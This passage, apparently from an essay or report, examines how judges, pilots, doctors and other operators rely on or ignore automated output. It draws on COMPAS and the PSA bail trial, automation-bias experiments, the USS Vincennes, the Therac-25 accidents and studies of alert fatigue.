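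Her remarks are better evidence for the encyclopedia's claim than anything in ProPublica's article, because she was one of the justices who decided how Wisconsin's judges may use COMPAS, and she said publicly that the court did not understand it.

### What the required warnings leave out

Bradley's opinion requires a written warning in every presentence report that contains a COMPAS assessment. Besides the limits on use, the warning should cover five points:

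- Northpointe has invoked trade secrecy to avoid disclosing how it weighs the factors or determines the scores.
- The scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately classifies minority offenders as higher risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has yet completed a validation study for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring as populations change.
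- Northpointe developed COMPAS for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

Bradley expected these warnings to help judges decide how much weight a score deserves. Suppose a judge reads them in a report that labels a young Black man "high risk". She learns that the label may overstate his risk, but not whether it usually does or by how much. She also does not learn how many people with that label were arrested again, over what period, or how this compares with people labelled "low". She has reason to trust the score less, but cannot tell whether to discount it slightly or ignore it.

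The warning about groups and individuals is also of limited help. Any estimate of what a person will do, including a judge's own, draws on experience of other people. An insurer knows that young drivers as a group crash more often, even though it cannot predict which of them will crash. The judge needs the rate for the group, which the warning does not provide.

Bradley mentions in the opinion that someone with no violent offence can get a high violence score, but she also left this out of the five warnings. Including it could correct the natural assumption that a high score means the person has committed a violent offence.

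The court could not have required Wisconsin figures because nobody had produced them. It could have required the warnings to include them once they existed, and Bradley did say that courts should update the warnings as research appears. Idaho had already gone further. A law that Bradley cites in a footnote requires many presentence reports there to include current reoffending rates for offenders at low, moderate and high risk, so a judge who reads "high" in those reports also sees the reoffending rate for that group.

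The limits on use work differently, because a judge can obey a rule against lengthening a sentence because of a score without knowing how accurate the score is. But other people can't easily tell whether the judge has obeyed. Bradley acknowledged that Horne had not seen the five warnings when he sentenced Loomis. She found no violation, partly because Horne said that the score had made no difference.

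### How judges interpret a label

Some judges evidently understand what the scores are for. Mark Boessenecker, a judge in Napa County, California, who trained other judges in using research at sentencing, told ProPublica that the scores helped him assign places in scarce treatment programmes. He warned colleagues that the scores do not show whether someone is dangerous or belongs in prison. He said a man who had molested a child every day for a year might be rated low risk because he had a job, while a drunk man might be rated high risk because he was homeless. Boessenecker and Babler had the same kind of information but drew quite different conclusions about what they could learn from it.

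Two judges are too few to show what most judges believe. Experiments on how judges reason are more systematic, though they do not test what judges know about COMPAS. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite work by Guthrie and colleagues in which judges who read invented cases gave too little weight to how common something is in general, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. This mistake matters most when the predicted event is rare. Only one in five of COMPAS's predictions of violence in Broward came true, so a judge there who took "high risk of violence" to mean "will probably be violent" would have been wrong about most defendants with that label, even if those defendants were more dangerous than average.

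Judges' accounts of their own reasoning are not reliable either. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 1975 study by Ebbesen and Konecni in which judges said they considered many factors when setting bail, including the charge, the criminal record, employment and local ties, but followed the prosecutor's recommendation almost exclusively. In an experiment by Dhami and Ayton, a simple rule using only two factors best described the bail decisions of about three-quarters of the participants. Hurley may be right that he had stopped using COMPAS, and Horne may be right that it made no difference, but only a comparison of decisions made with and without a score can show how much scores matter.

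### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

Researchers made such a comparison in Dane County, Wisconsin, with a different tool, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the study as the first real-world randomised trial of how algorithmic risk scores affect judges' decisions. The decisions were about release before trial, so the study is closer to Broward's use of scores than to the sentencing of Zilly and Loomis.

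The PSA scores an arrested person's risk of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. Rules then turn the scores and some local considerations into a recommendation. The judge can order cash bail, which requires the person to deposit money before release, or accept a signature bond, which is a signed promise to return. Clerks calculated the PSA in every case but gave the judge the printout only if the case number was even. The judge always had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and lawyers sometimes added information about the person's job, family or record. The analysis covers 1,891 cases from the first year.

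The clerks calculated a recommendation even when they withheld it from the judge, so researchers could count how often her decisions matched recommendations she had not seen. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) gives the counts used to calculate the percentages in this table.

| Judge's decision and PSA recommendation | PSA withheld (943 cases) | PSA shown (948 cases) |
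|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, as recommended | 510 | 543 |
| Cash bail, as recommended | 149 | 173 |
| Signature bond, against a recommendation of cash bail | 195 | 162 |
| Cash bail, against a recommendation of a signature bond | 89 | 70 |
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |

The judge agreed with the PSA in three-quarters of the cases where she saw its recommendation, but almost as often where she did not, so the agreement rate alone does not show that she usually followed it. Most cases are easy enough for a judge and a formula to reach the same answer independently. Even two people deciding at random would often agree if both usually chose a signature bond. At the control group's rates of bonds and bail, they would agree in about 57% of cases. Showing the judge the recommendation raised agreement by an estimated 5.6 percentage points, the difference between the two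 columns. The standard error is 2.0, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 10 points.

The overall share of people who had to post bail hardly changed, at 25% without the PSA and 26% with it, but seeing the recommendations moved the judge's decisions closer to them. When the PSA recommended bail, she ordered it in 43% of cases without seeing the recommendation and 52% after seeing it. When the PSA recommended a signature bond, she ordered bail anyway in 15% of cases without seeing the recommendation and 11% after seeing it.

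More agreement is an improvement only if it produces fewer mistakes, and mistakes are hard to count. If the judge releases someone who then commits a crime, the error is visible. If she orders bail for someone who would have behaved well without it, nobody can observe the mistake, because nobody knows what that person would have done. Randomisation gets around part of this problem. The share of people wrongly given bail equals

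(share who would behave well if released) − (share released who did behave well).

The first quantity is unknown, but it should be about the same in both groups because clerks in effect assigned cases at random. It therefore cancels out when researchers subtract one group's error rate from the other's, so they can find out whether the PSA changed the error rate without knowing the rate in either group.

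In Imai and colleagues' counts of new crimes, for example, 52.4% of people were released on a signature bond and committed no new crime when the judge did not have the PSA. With the PSA, the figure was 53.1%, so the share of people wrongly given bail fell by about 0.7 points. The share who were released and did commit a new crime fell from 22.4% to 21.3%. Both changes are small enough to be due to chance. Ben-Michael and colleagues, who analysed a slightly updated version of the data, found no statistically significant change in either kind of error for missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes.

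The judge should not necessarily have deferred more to the PSA. It recommended bail in about 36% of cases, much more often than she ordered it. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated that replacing her decisions with the PSA's recommendations would have produced more errors for missed court dates and violent crimes. In particular, it would have imposed bail on more people who did not need it. Yet they found no sign that seeing the recommendations made her better at choosing which ones to reject.

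Imai and colleagues found evidence, which they call only suggestive, that seeing the PSA may have made the judge more lenient towards women at all levels of risk and stricter towards men whom the PSA rated as risky. This evidence comes from a preliminary data set in which about a fifth of the people were women. Seeing the PSA had no substantial effect on racial differences.

### How far the trial's result extends

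*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) reports that only one judge took part in the trial. If so, the 1,891 cases give a fairly precise estimate of how that judge responded to the PSA but reveal little about how much judges differ. Another judge might have followed it almost always or ignored it.

Raji and Liu also argue that the trial's design may have affected the judge's behaviour. The usual analysis assumes that showing a score in one case has no effect on the next, but people like to decide similar cases in similar ways. A judge who gets a score in only half her cases may ignore it to treat everyone alike. In Raji and Liu's simple model, a judge starts following recommendations only once the share of cases with a score passes some threshold. If the threshold were 60%, a trial that showed scores in half the cases would find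 no effect, while a court that showed them in every case would see a large one. A judge might also learn from the printouts which features the PSA treats as risky and apply the same reasoning when she has no printout. That would make the two groups of cases look more alike and hide some of the tool's influence. These are hypotheses, which Raji and Liu explore in simulations, but they are reasons not to treat the 5.6 points as the effect of adopting the PSA throughout a court.

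The published figures also come from interim data, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present them to illustrate their method. The trial continued for about 30 months. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, January 2024) summarised the final report for the county. The Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review* describes the decision-makers as court commissioners, who are free to depart from the recommendations.

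### Overrides in other courts

Since the early 2000s, Virginia judges have received a risk assessment at sentencing that is meant to identify people convicted of nonviolent felonies who could safely avoid prison. According to a state report cited by ProPublica, judges using the tool sent nearly half of such defendants to alternatives to prison in 2014. Like the agreement rate in Dane County, this figure does not show what judges would have decided without the tool.

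In Stevenson and Doleac's study of the Virginia tool, as summarised by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, judges often overrode the tool's recommendations, and its influence shrank over time. A defendant's age, marital status, employment and race all helped predict when a judge would do so. The first three were associated with more lenient sentences, but Black defendants received longer ones. Judges who override a tool may therefore be correcting its mistakes or adding biases of their own, and researchers cannot distinguish the two by counting overrides.

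Stevenson and Doleac also estimated what would have happened if judges had always followed the recommendations to avoid prison. Sentences would have been shorter and fewer people would have gone to prison, but reoffending would have risen slightly. This estimate is tentative because it assumes that the people judges imprisoned would have reoffended at the same rate as the people they released with the same score. If judges noticed signs of danger that the score missed, reoffending would have risen more.

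Angelova and colleagues tried to find out which overrides improve decisions. They studied 62 judges in a court that assigned cases at random, so differences in results could not simply be due to some judges getting easier cases. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that some of these judges did better than the algorithm's recommendations. Angelova and colleagues then collected details from case reports that might explain the difference. The more successful judges were less likely to release people whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or a violent charge against an adult. The less successful judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, although such an address did little to predict misconduct.

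These findings bear on the case of Herbert, the personnel manager who could not tell whether to trust his own ranking or the computer's. Some judges know things that make their overrides worthwhile, but others probably feel just as sure when they react to an out-of-state address. A judge cannot tell from a single case which kind she is, because she would need to compare the results of her overrides with the results of following the advice. The study covered only 62 judges, so its evidence about which facts matter is suggestive, and it provides no general rule for when to override.

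Pooled studies suggest a larger effect than the Dane County trial, but they are weaker evidence. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review by Viljoen and colleagues of 22 observational studies, which found that using risk tools was associated with less imprisonment (odds ratio 0.63). If half of a group would have gone to prison without a tool, this ratio means about 39% would with one. Reoffending was also slightly lower. But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. Courts that adopt a risk tool may be trying to reduce imprisonment in other ways at the same time, and a before-and-after comparison would count the effects of those efforts as effects of the tool.

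### Whether judges rely too much on scores

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from this research that risk tools have had at most modest effects on judges' decisions. They see no sign that judges rely on the tools too heavily or use them as mental shortcuts, and they regard the declining influence of Virginia's tool as reassuring. They write that judges who saw the PSA followed it 70% of the time, but in the interim counts 70% is the rate for cases in which the judge did not see it. The rate for cases in which the judge did see it was 75.5%. The difference is still small, so the correction does not weaken their conclusion.

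The conclusion is sound as a description of the average. Judges do not usually hand their decisions over to a computer, and the encyclopedia's statement that judges based their sentences on COMPAS is too strong if it is meant to describe what they usually do. But a small average effect can conceal large effects on a few people. If a score changes the decision in one case in twenty, most defendants will be unaffected, but someone like Zilly may spend another six months in prison. Such cases would barely change the average result in a trial of the scores, and a trial that measures only whether a judge agrees with a recommendation of bail or release would also miss changes in sentence length.

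It is also uncertain how far results for the PSA apply to COMPAS. The PSA uses age and eight factors from criminal history, and the organisation behind it publishes the factors and how the tool combines them. The Dane County printout included the criminal history and age information behind the scores. A judge who sees a high score for the risk of missing court can find out that it comes from two missed hearings long ago and decide that they no longer matter, or notice that she has already taken them into account.

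A judge with a COMPAS score can do neither with any confidence. Because the score's workings are secret, she might distrust it and ignore it, as Hurley said he did. She might also defer to it because she cannot find its mistakes, or treat it as independent confirmation of a record that it largely repeats. The Dane County trial cannot show which reaction is most common, because its judge never had to use a score whose workings she could not inspect.

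## Why people accept wrong output

A judge who cannot inspect a risk score may ignore it or defer to it. Psychologists have studied deference to machines since the 1990s, mostly by giving pilots or students a simulated task and a computer to help with it. They call it automation bias when people rely on automated output more than its accuracy warrants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on computing also uses the term for relying on a machine too little, but that is a different failing with different causes.

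Someone without a decision aid has to look at the evidence before she has an answer. With an aid, she often gets the answer first. Because that answer is usually right, she has less reason to search, and she may stop before she reaches evidence that contradicts it. Even if that evidence is in front of her, she may overlook it or give it too little weight.

Psychologists distinguish two errors that can result. A commission error is acting on wrong advice, as when a doctor orders a biopsy because software marked a harmless shadow on a scan. An omission error is missing a problem that the system failed to flag, as when a doctor overlooks a tumour because the software marked nothing. Omission errors are harder to guard against. Wrong advice gives the doctor a specific claim to check, but when the software marks nothing, she can catch a missed tumour only by examining the whole scan herself, which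 is the work the software was supposed to save her.

### The flight-simulator experiments

The psychologist Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier, a researcher at NASA's Ames centre, ran the founding experiments. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes one with 80 students. They had to keep a moving circle centred with a joystick, press a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map, and press another whenever a gauge entered its red zone. Half also had a computerised monitor that alerted them to these events and gave instructions for responding. The experimenters told this group that the monitor was sometimes wrong but that the gauges and the map were always right.

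Each student faced 100 events over eight simulated flights. The monitor did not announce six of them, and for another six it gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. Students with the monitor missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. (Skitka's discussion implies a miss rate of 35% for the first group, but her averages give 41%.) Students with the monitor obeyed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Nearly a quarter of these students obeyed all six, and only one obeyed none.

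These students thought the monitor was fallible. It announced 94% of events, but their average guess was 81%. They also underestimated how often its instructions were right. People can therefore follow a machine when it is wrong even if they know it makes mistakes and overestimate how many. On the looser view of foresight, such people could not easily claim ignorance as an excuse.

Over all 100 events, students with the monitor responded correctly to 88.7 on average and students without it to 83.7, so the monitor prevented more mistakes than it caused. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) summarises what appears to be the same experiment by saying that people without the aid outperformed people with it, which is true of the events the monitor failed to announce but not of all the events together.

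### Failing to look and failing to notice

Students who obeyed a wrong instruction may never have looked at the gauges, or they may have looked and believed the computer anyway. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes weak automation bias, in which people do not look at readily available contrary evidence, from strong automation bias, in which they know of the evidence and still follow the machine. The article links the weak form to negligence.

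Skitka tried to separate the two with a written scenario. Seventy students imagined flying a twin-engine airliner, hearing a bang and smelling smoke. The computer reported a fire in engine 1, but the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. The students chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the scenario, which varied the reliability of the computer and the gauges and the distance to the nearest airport. They mostly followed whichever source was more reliable. When both sources were equally reliable, they showed no significant preference for the computer.

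Skitka concluded that commission errors in the simulator came from failing to check the gauges, because students who knew what both sources indicated did not discount the gauges. But the scenario made the conflict impossible to miss, whereas a student steering with a joystick in the simulator may glance at a gauge without registering what it shows.

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2012), Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch found evidence that this happens. They had engineering students supervise a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When something broke, a computer aid displayed a diagnosis, which students could check by clicking on the relevant readings, such as tank levels and flow rates. Each reading then stayed visible for ten seconds, and the software recorded every click.

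Up to half of the students with an aid accepted its first wrong diagnosis. Of the 18 who did, 7 had skipped some of the readings they needed to check it. The other 11 had opened all of them, even though the readings contradicted the diagnosis. Students who caught the mistake spent much longer than usual on each reading, presumably because they had noticed the conflict. Those who opened the contradictory readings but missed the mistake spent no longer than they did when the aid was right. Manzey and colleagues suspect that these students were still going through the check but no longer paying attention.

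In a second experiment, the researchers stopped the simulation right after each student's decision on a wrong diagnosis and asked what the student had just seen. The results suggest that people follow wrong advice for three reasons: they skip part of the check, they look at the contrary evidence without taking it in, or they notice it and discount it. Looking at the evidence without taking it in fits neither the weak nor the strong form of automation bias, because the person has consulted the evidence but does not know what it shows. A hospital's record of which scans a doctor opened therefore cannot prove that she knew what was on them.

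People also checked the aid more carefully after seeing it fail. In the second experiment, some students saw the aid fail at the start of a two-hour session. During the session they opened 97.4% of the readings needed to verify its correct diagnoses, compared with 92.0% for students who had not seen it fail. Their trust fell sharply after the failure and recovered slowly. Manzey and colleagues suggest that each correct output makes checking seem a little less worthwhile, so people may check least when an aid has worked well for a long time.

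### An experiment with 2,784 participants

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested how people review suggestions from AI. The researchers recruited 2,784 paid participants through Prolific, an online platform. Each participant saw ten tables from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Each table came with a figure that was correct "according to the AI", and the participant had to decide whether the figure was right. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves to control where the mistakes appeared.

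Half of the participants saw three correct figures first, and the other half saw three wrong ones. This made no difference to how they judged the remaining seven, four of which were wrong. The result seems to conflict with the effect of an early failure in the life-support simulation, but participants who missed the early mistakes had no reason to become more careful.

The kind of mistake mattered much more. Participants caught 82% of the mistyped numbers and about 77% of the numbers taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of the mistakes that required an understanding of the reporting rules. In one table, only someone who knew the rules could tell that the suggested figure was right, and just 21% of participants accepted it. Many participants probably lacked the knowledge to judge the figure, however hard they tried. Since everyone received suggestions, the experiment cannot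 show how many of the same mistakes people would have made without them.

People with favourable views of AI accepted more wrong figures and were less accurate overall. Sceptics caught more mistakes, though they also rejected more correct figures. Beck and colleagues found that these attitudes predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity. However, fewer than half of the participants answered the attitude questions, and people who dislike AI may differ from those who like it in other ways that affect how well they read a table.

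### Effort, workload and being held to account

Beck and colleagues also tested whether people accept wrong output to save work. Half the participants had to type the correct number whenever they rejected a figure, while the others only had to mark it as incorrect. Those who had to type rejected fewer figures overall, so they accepted more wrong figures but also rejected fewer correct ones. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for age, attitudes, time spent and other characteristics.

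In the life-support simulation, students checked almost everything when verifying a diagnosis took a few clicks. They skipped more of the check when the fault was complicated and they had to try out control actions to confirm the diagnosis. People also monitor automation poorly when they have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete for their attention, according to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier experiments. A judge with a long list of bail hearings or a doctor on a busy ward is closer to this situation than a volunteer with one table on a screen.

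In the annotation experiment, Beck and colleagues offered half of the participants a bonus of £0.75 if they finished among the most accurate 10%, but this did not improve accuracy. The bonus may have been too small or too hard to win, or people may already have been doing their best.

Making people account for their performance has had mixed results. In one simulator experiment with professional pilots, holding them accountable had no significant effect on performance. However, pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. Feeling accountable may make pilots careful, or careful pilots may feel more accountable. Some of the pilots also remembered seeing signals that they would have expected to see but that had never appeared, so even an honest account of why someone trusted a machine can be wrong.

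Adding a second person does not necessarily help either. Skitka repeated the flight task with 48 students working alone and 48 pairs, and the pairs made as many errors of both kinds as the individuals. Neither telling students that they must verify every instruction nor adding the word "Verify" to the display significantly reduced errors. Teaching them about omission and commission errors reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but did not help them notice events that the monitor did not announce.

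### Whether the findings apply to experts

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) compares experiments on AI systems that give reasons for their recommendations. Many of the studies found automation bias, but others found little or none, and the results were mixed on whether experts in the relevant field show it. Experts may be less prone to it because they can often reach a decision from the raw data and compare it with the machine's answer. Ziadeh and Knoche also complain that researchers do too little testing with the systems' intended users. Other participants, such as students and paid online workers, may have little at stake and know little about the task.

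Experts can accept wrong output too. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found poor monitoring among both experts and novices, and found that simple practice did not fix it. Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots had to deal with ice forming on their aircraft. A computer aid helped the pilots when it was right, but when it was wrong they did worse than pilots with no aid, even though they could feel from the aircraft's movements that the advice did not fit. The harm was greater when the aid told them what to do than when it only reported where the ice was.

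*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports a study of clinicians using selective prediction, in which a system withholds its output when it is too uncertain. This reduced the harm from automation bias overall, but clinicians missed more conditions (false negatives), possibly because some of them took the missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. That would be an omission error.

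There is still little evidence from ordinary workplaces. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 studies and described research on workplaces that use modern AI as limited. The experiments show that automation bias occurs, including among professionals, but a rate of 41% in a flight simulator does not predict how often a radiologist or a judge will make the same error.

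### When deferring is reasonable

Accepting a wrong output does not by itself show that someone relied on the machine too much. Suppose a scan either shows a tumour or does not, and an aid gives the right answer with probability *a*. A doctor overrides a share *c* of its wrong outputs and a share *d* of its right ones. Because there are only two possible answers, overriding a wrong output always gives the right one. Her accuracy with the aid is therefore

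*a*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *a*)*c*.

If she accepted every output, her accuracy would be *a*. Overriding helps only if

(1 − *a*)*c* > *ad*,

which means that she must correct more mistakes than she introduces. With *a* = 0.9, the aid is right nine times for each time it is wrong, so she must be more than nine times as likely to override a wrong output as a right one. The table shows how four doctors would do with 1,000 scans, on which the aid gives 900 right outputs and 100 wrong ones.

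| Doctor | Wrong outputs corrected | Right outputs overturned | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 90% |
| Overrides 60% of wrong outputs and 5% of right ones | 60 | 45 | 91.5% |
| Overrides 60% of wrong outputs and 10% of right ones | 60 | 90 | 87% |
| Overrides 20% of outputs without being able to tell which are wrong | 20 | 180 | 74% |

The doctor who overrides 10% of right outputs catches most of the aid's mistakes and rarely objects to a right answer, but she would still do better to accept everything. If she overrides the aid whenever she disagrees with it, the final answer is always her own, and she is exactly as accurate as she would be alone. To benefit from the aid, she has to accept its answer over her own at least sometimes, and to do better than the aid, she also has to recognise enough of the cases where she should override it. Herbert, the personnel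 manager, was stuck because he could not recognise those cases.

Skitka's flight experiment is a rough example. The monitor was right on 88 of the 100 events. Students who had it responded correctly to about 83 of those 88, and to 5.6 of the 12 on which it was silent or wrong. Compared with copying the monitor every time, they lost about 5 correct responses and gained 5.6, so their total of 88.7 was almost the same as the monitor's 88. Some of the losses were probably slips rather than deliberate overrides. The students could have done much better because they had a perfect check in front of them. Someone without such a check may have no better policy than to accept every output, and if she then acts on a wrong one, she has not relied on the aid more than its accuracy warrants.

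The formula also suggests that the sceptics' success in Beck and colleagues' annotation experiment may have depended on how often the suggestions were wrong. Only three of the seven figures that counted were right, so *a* was about 0.43, and anyone who accepted everything would have scored 43%. Suppose a participant correctly judges 70% of the right figures and 70% of the wrong ones. Her checking would raise accuracy from 43% to 70% with these suggestions, but lower it from 90% to 70% with a system that is right 90% of the time. The experiment therefore shows that scepticism helps when a system is usually wrong, but not that sceptics would do better with a good one.

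The formula treats every mistake as equally bad, which is often false. Suppose that 90% of the aid's "no tumour" outputs are right, but that missing a tumour is twenty times as harmful as ordering an unnecessary test. A doctor who cannot tell the right outputs from the wrong ones should then test all the patients it clears, even though most of the tests will find nothing. If she knows that the aid is less accurate on certain cases, such as blurred scans, she should use its accuracy on those cases, which may be low enough that her own judgement is more reliable.

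### The USS Vincennes

In 1988 the American missile cruiser USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking military aircraft and shot it down, killing all 290 passengers. The ship carried Aegis, a defence system that could automatically track and target missiles and enemy aircraft. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the disaster as an example of what can happen when people rely too much on automation.

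It is unclear from the encyclopedia's account whether Aegis gave the Vincennes's own crew wrong data or they misread correct data, so that description may not fit them. If the data were wrong, the crew may have accepted wrong output, and one could ask what else they might have checked. If the data were right, the misidentification was not automation bias, and closer attention to the computer might have saved the airliner.

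The case for automation bias is stronger with the crews of two other warships nearby. They had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian but did not dispute the Vincennes's identification. According to the encyclopedia, their captains believed that Aegis gave the Vincennes information they did not have. Lieutenant Richard Thomas, who served on one of these ships, recalled that they called the cruiser "Robocruiser" and that "she always seemed to have a picture".

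The captains had some reason for their belief. If a ship with better equipment usually identifies aircraft more accurately, a captain who cannot tell when it is wrong will make fewer mistakes by deferring to it. But the identification came from the Vincennes's crew, who could be wrong even with a system as good as Aegis. Without overruling them, either captain could have reported that his own ship had identified the aircraft as civilian. A justified report might have made the Vincennes's crew check again, and a needless one would have done little harm compared with the loss of 290 lives.

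## Why people ignore correct output

The captains near the Vincennes trusted another ship's computer over their own identification. Users can also make the opposite mistake and disregard automated output that is accurate enough to deserve weight. This under-reliance often begins with false alarms.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

Suppose a dangerous event occurs in 1 of every 1,000 cases. An alarm catches 99% of these events but also sounds in 5% of safe cases. In 100,000 cases, the results are:

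| | Dangerous cases | Safe cases |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm sounds | 99 | 4,995 |
| Alarm stays silent | 1 | 94,905 |

The alarm sounds 5,094 times, but only 99 of those alarms, about 2%, are real. Safe cases are so common that the 5% that set off the alarm far outnumber the dangerous ones. Catching every dangerous event would barely help, since 100 of 5,095 alarms would then be real. For half of the alarms to be real, the designer would have to cut the false positive rate from 5% to about 0.1%, but a less sensitive alarm usually misses more real events.

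The user hears the alarms one at a time, without seeing this table, and there is an even chance that her first 35 will all be false. Real and false alarms sound the same, so if she learns to dismiss every alarm, she will be right 98% of the time but will also dismiss all 99 real ones.

Whether this is sensible depends on what the user must give up to check. When the alarm sounds, danger is about 19 times as likely as usual. Checking is worthwhile if the harm it would prevent is more than about 51 times as bad as the burden of one check. If a check takes five minutes, the user spends a little over four hours for each real event she finds, which is well worth it to save a life. But a nurse with several patients may have to leave one who needs her in order to check on another who is probably fine. She may then be right to ignore some alarms, even though one of them will eventually be real.

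Hospital alarms can be about as unreliable as the one in the example. *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses* cites studies in which 74% to 99% of alarms needed no attention or treatment. Staff exposed to so many needless alarms respond more slowly and less often, which researchers call alarm fatigue, or alert fatigue when the warnings appear on a computer screen. According to *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue in intensive care*, the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, reported 98 alarm-related injuries to patients between January 2009 and June 2012, 80 of them fatal. It is unclear from this total how many of these patients had a real alarm that somebody dismissed.

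### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer patients with electrons or X-rays. In the 1980s it gave six patients massive overdoses. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) shows that the machine's error messages gave one operator much less information than the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account suggests. The encyclopedia presents this as a case of distrust, in which the operator had grown used to error messages, tended to ignore them, and so failed to notice that the machine was set to overdose a patient.

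On 21 March 1986, an experienced operator at the East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler was treating a man due to receive 180 rads of electrons to his back. She typed "x" for X-ray instead of "e" for electron, a common slip because most treatments used X-rays, and quickly corrected it. The screen displayed "verified" and "beam ready", so she started the beam. The machine shut down and displayed "Malfunction 54" and "treatment pause", which indicated a low-priority problem. A sheet on the side of the machine described Malfunction 54 only as a "dose input 2" error. A technician from the manufacturer, AECL, later testified that this meant a dose either too high or too low, but the hospital's manuals did not include that explanation. The dose display showed 6 units delivered out of the 202 she had requested, which suggested that the dose was too low.

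The operator pressed P for "proceed", as she normally did after a pause, and the same messages appeared. The first beam had already injured the patient, and the second hit him as he was getting up to find help. She sat outside the shielded treatment room, and neither the video nor the audio monitor was working, so she didn't know that something was wrong until he pounded on the door. Later simulations suggested that he had received between 16,500 and 25,000 rads, and he died five months after the accident.

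The software had a fault that appeared only when an operator edited the settings quickly, as experienced operators do. One part of the program registered the edit but another did not. The display may have shown an underdose because the real dose exceeded what the machine's sensors could measure, and the program did not warn operators when this happened.

Operators had also learned to expect harmless interruptions. *The Operator Interface*, a sidebar to the investigation, explains that some error messages consisted of the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64, and that an operator could press P up to five times before the machine required a reset. An operator involved in one of the overdoses testified that the machine often stopped, frequently because of a low dose rate. Her instructors had told her about "so many safety mechanisms" that she thought an overdose was virtually impossible.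 A therapist at another clinic reported that the machine produced an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days, and that staff attributed them to underdoses.

The Tyler operator saw a correct error code, but it was nearly meaningless and did not clearly warn her of an overdose. She gave it too little weight partly because she put too much trust in the dose reading, which was clear but wrong.

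The hospital tested the machine and found nothing wrong. An AECL engineer reportedly explained that it could not overdose a patient, and treatments resumed on 7 April. Four days later, the same operator made and corrected the same typing mistake while treating another man, and Malfunction 54 appeared again. This time the intercom worked. She heard the patient moaning, rushed in, and told the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, that the machine seemed to have burned someone else. Hager took the machine out of service at once. The patient died three weeks later. The operator had seen the same message in both accidents, but in the second she could hear the patient and remembered the first.

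### How often doctors override alerts

When a doctor prescribes a drug electronically, software may warn her that it could interact with another drug, cause an allergic reaction or harm someone with weak kidneys. She can usually override the alert. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025), a preprint that had not yet been peer reviewed, pooled studies of interaction alerts and estimated that clinicians overrode 79.8% of them. Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%.

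A high override rate does not show under-reliance if most of the overrides were appropriate. Researchers usually test this by having pharmacists or doctors compare each override with the patient's records and medical guidelines. O'Sullivan and colleagues found studies in which 3.2% of overrides were inappropriate and others in which more than 90% were. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found that the share of appropriate overrides ranged from 63% to 100% for allergy alerts and from 0% to 95% for interaction alerts. Each study used its own criteria, which probably explains some of this variation.

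*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 overrides by the 62 primary-care providers who overrode drug interaction alerts most often. Even in this group, reviewers considered 68% of the overrides appropriate. The other 158 exposed patients to dangers including heart damage, sharp falls in blood pressure and serotonin syndrome, a potentially fatal drug reaction.

An alert can also be correct but irrelevant to the patient. *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* (Bauer, Busse and colleagues, 2025) covers 160 patients at a German university hospital, for whom the software produced 1,799 alerts. Pharmacists checked 647 of them, nearly all of which the software had classed as severe. The content was correct in 535, but only 105 mattered for the particular patient. For example, the software correctly warned that taking candesartan and spironolactone together can raise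 potassium to dangerous levels, but the pharmacists considered the alert irrelevant if the patient's potassium was normal. They intervened 86 times because of an alert and 158 times over problems that no alert had prompted them to address. A doctor who assumes that no alert means no problem would therefore miss many problems.

Overriding an alert does not always mean ignoring it. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* points out that a doctor may override a warning and then stop one of the drugs or order a heart tracing. The software records only the override. However, more than half of the doctors surveyed in *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* admitted that they sometimes delete alerts without reading them thoroughly, and when they do, even a justified override is partly luck.

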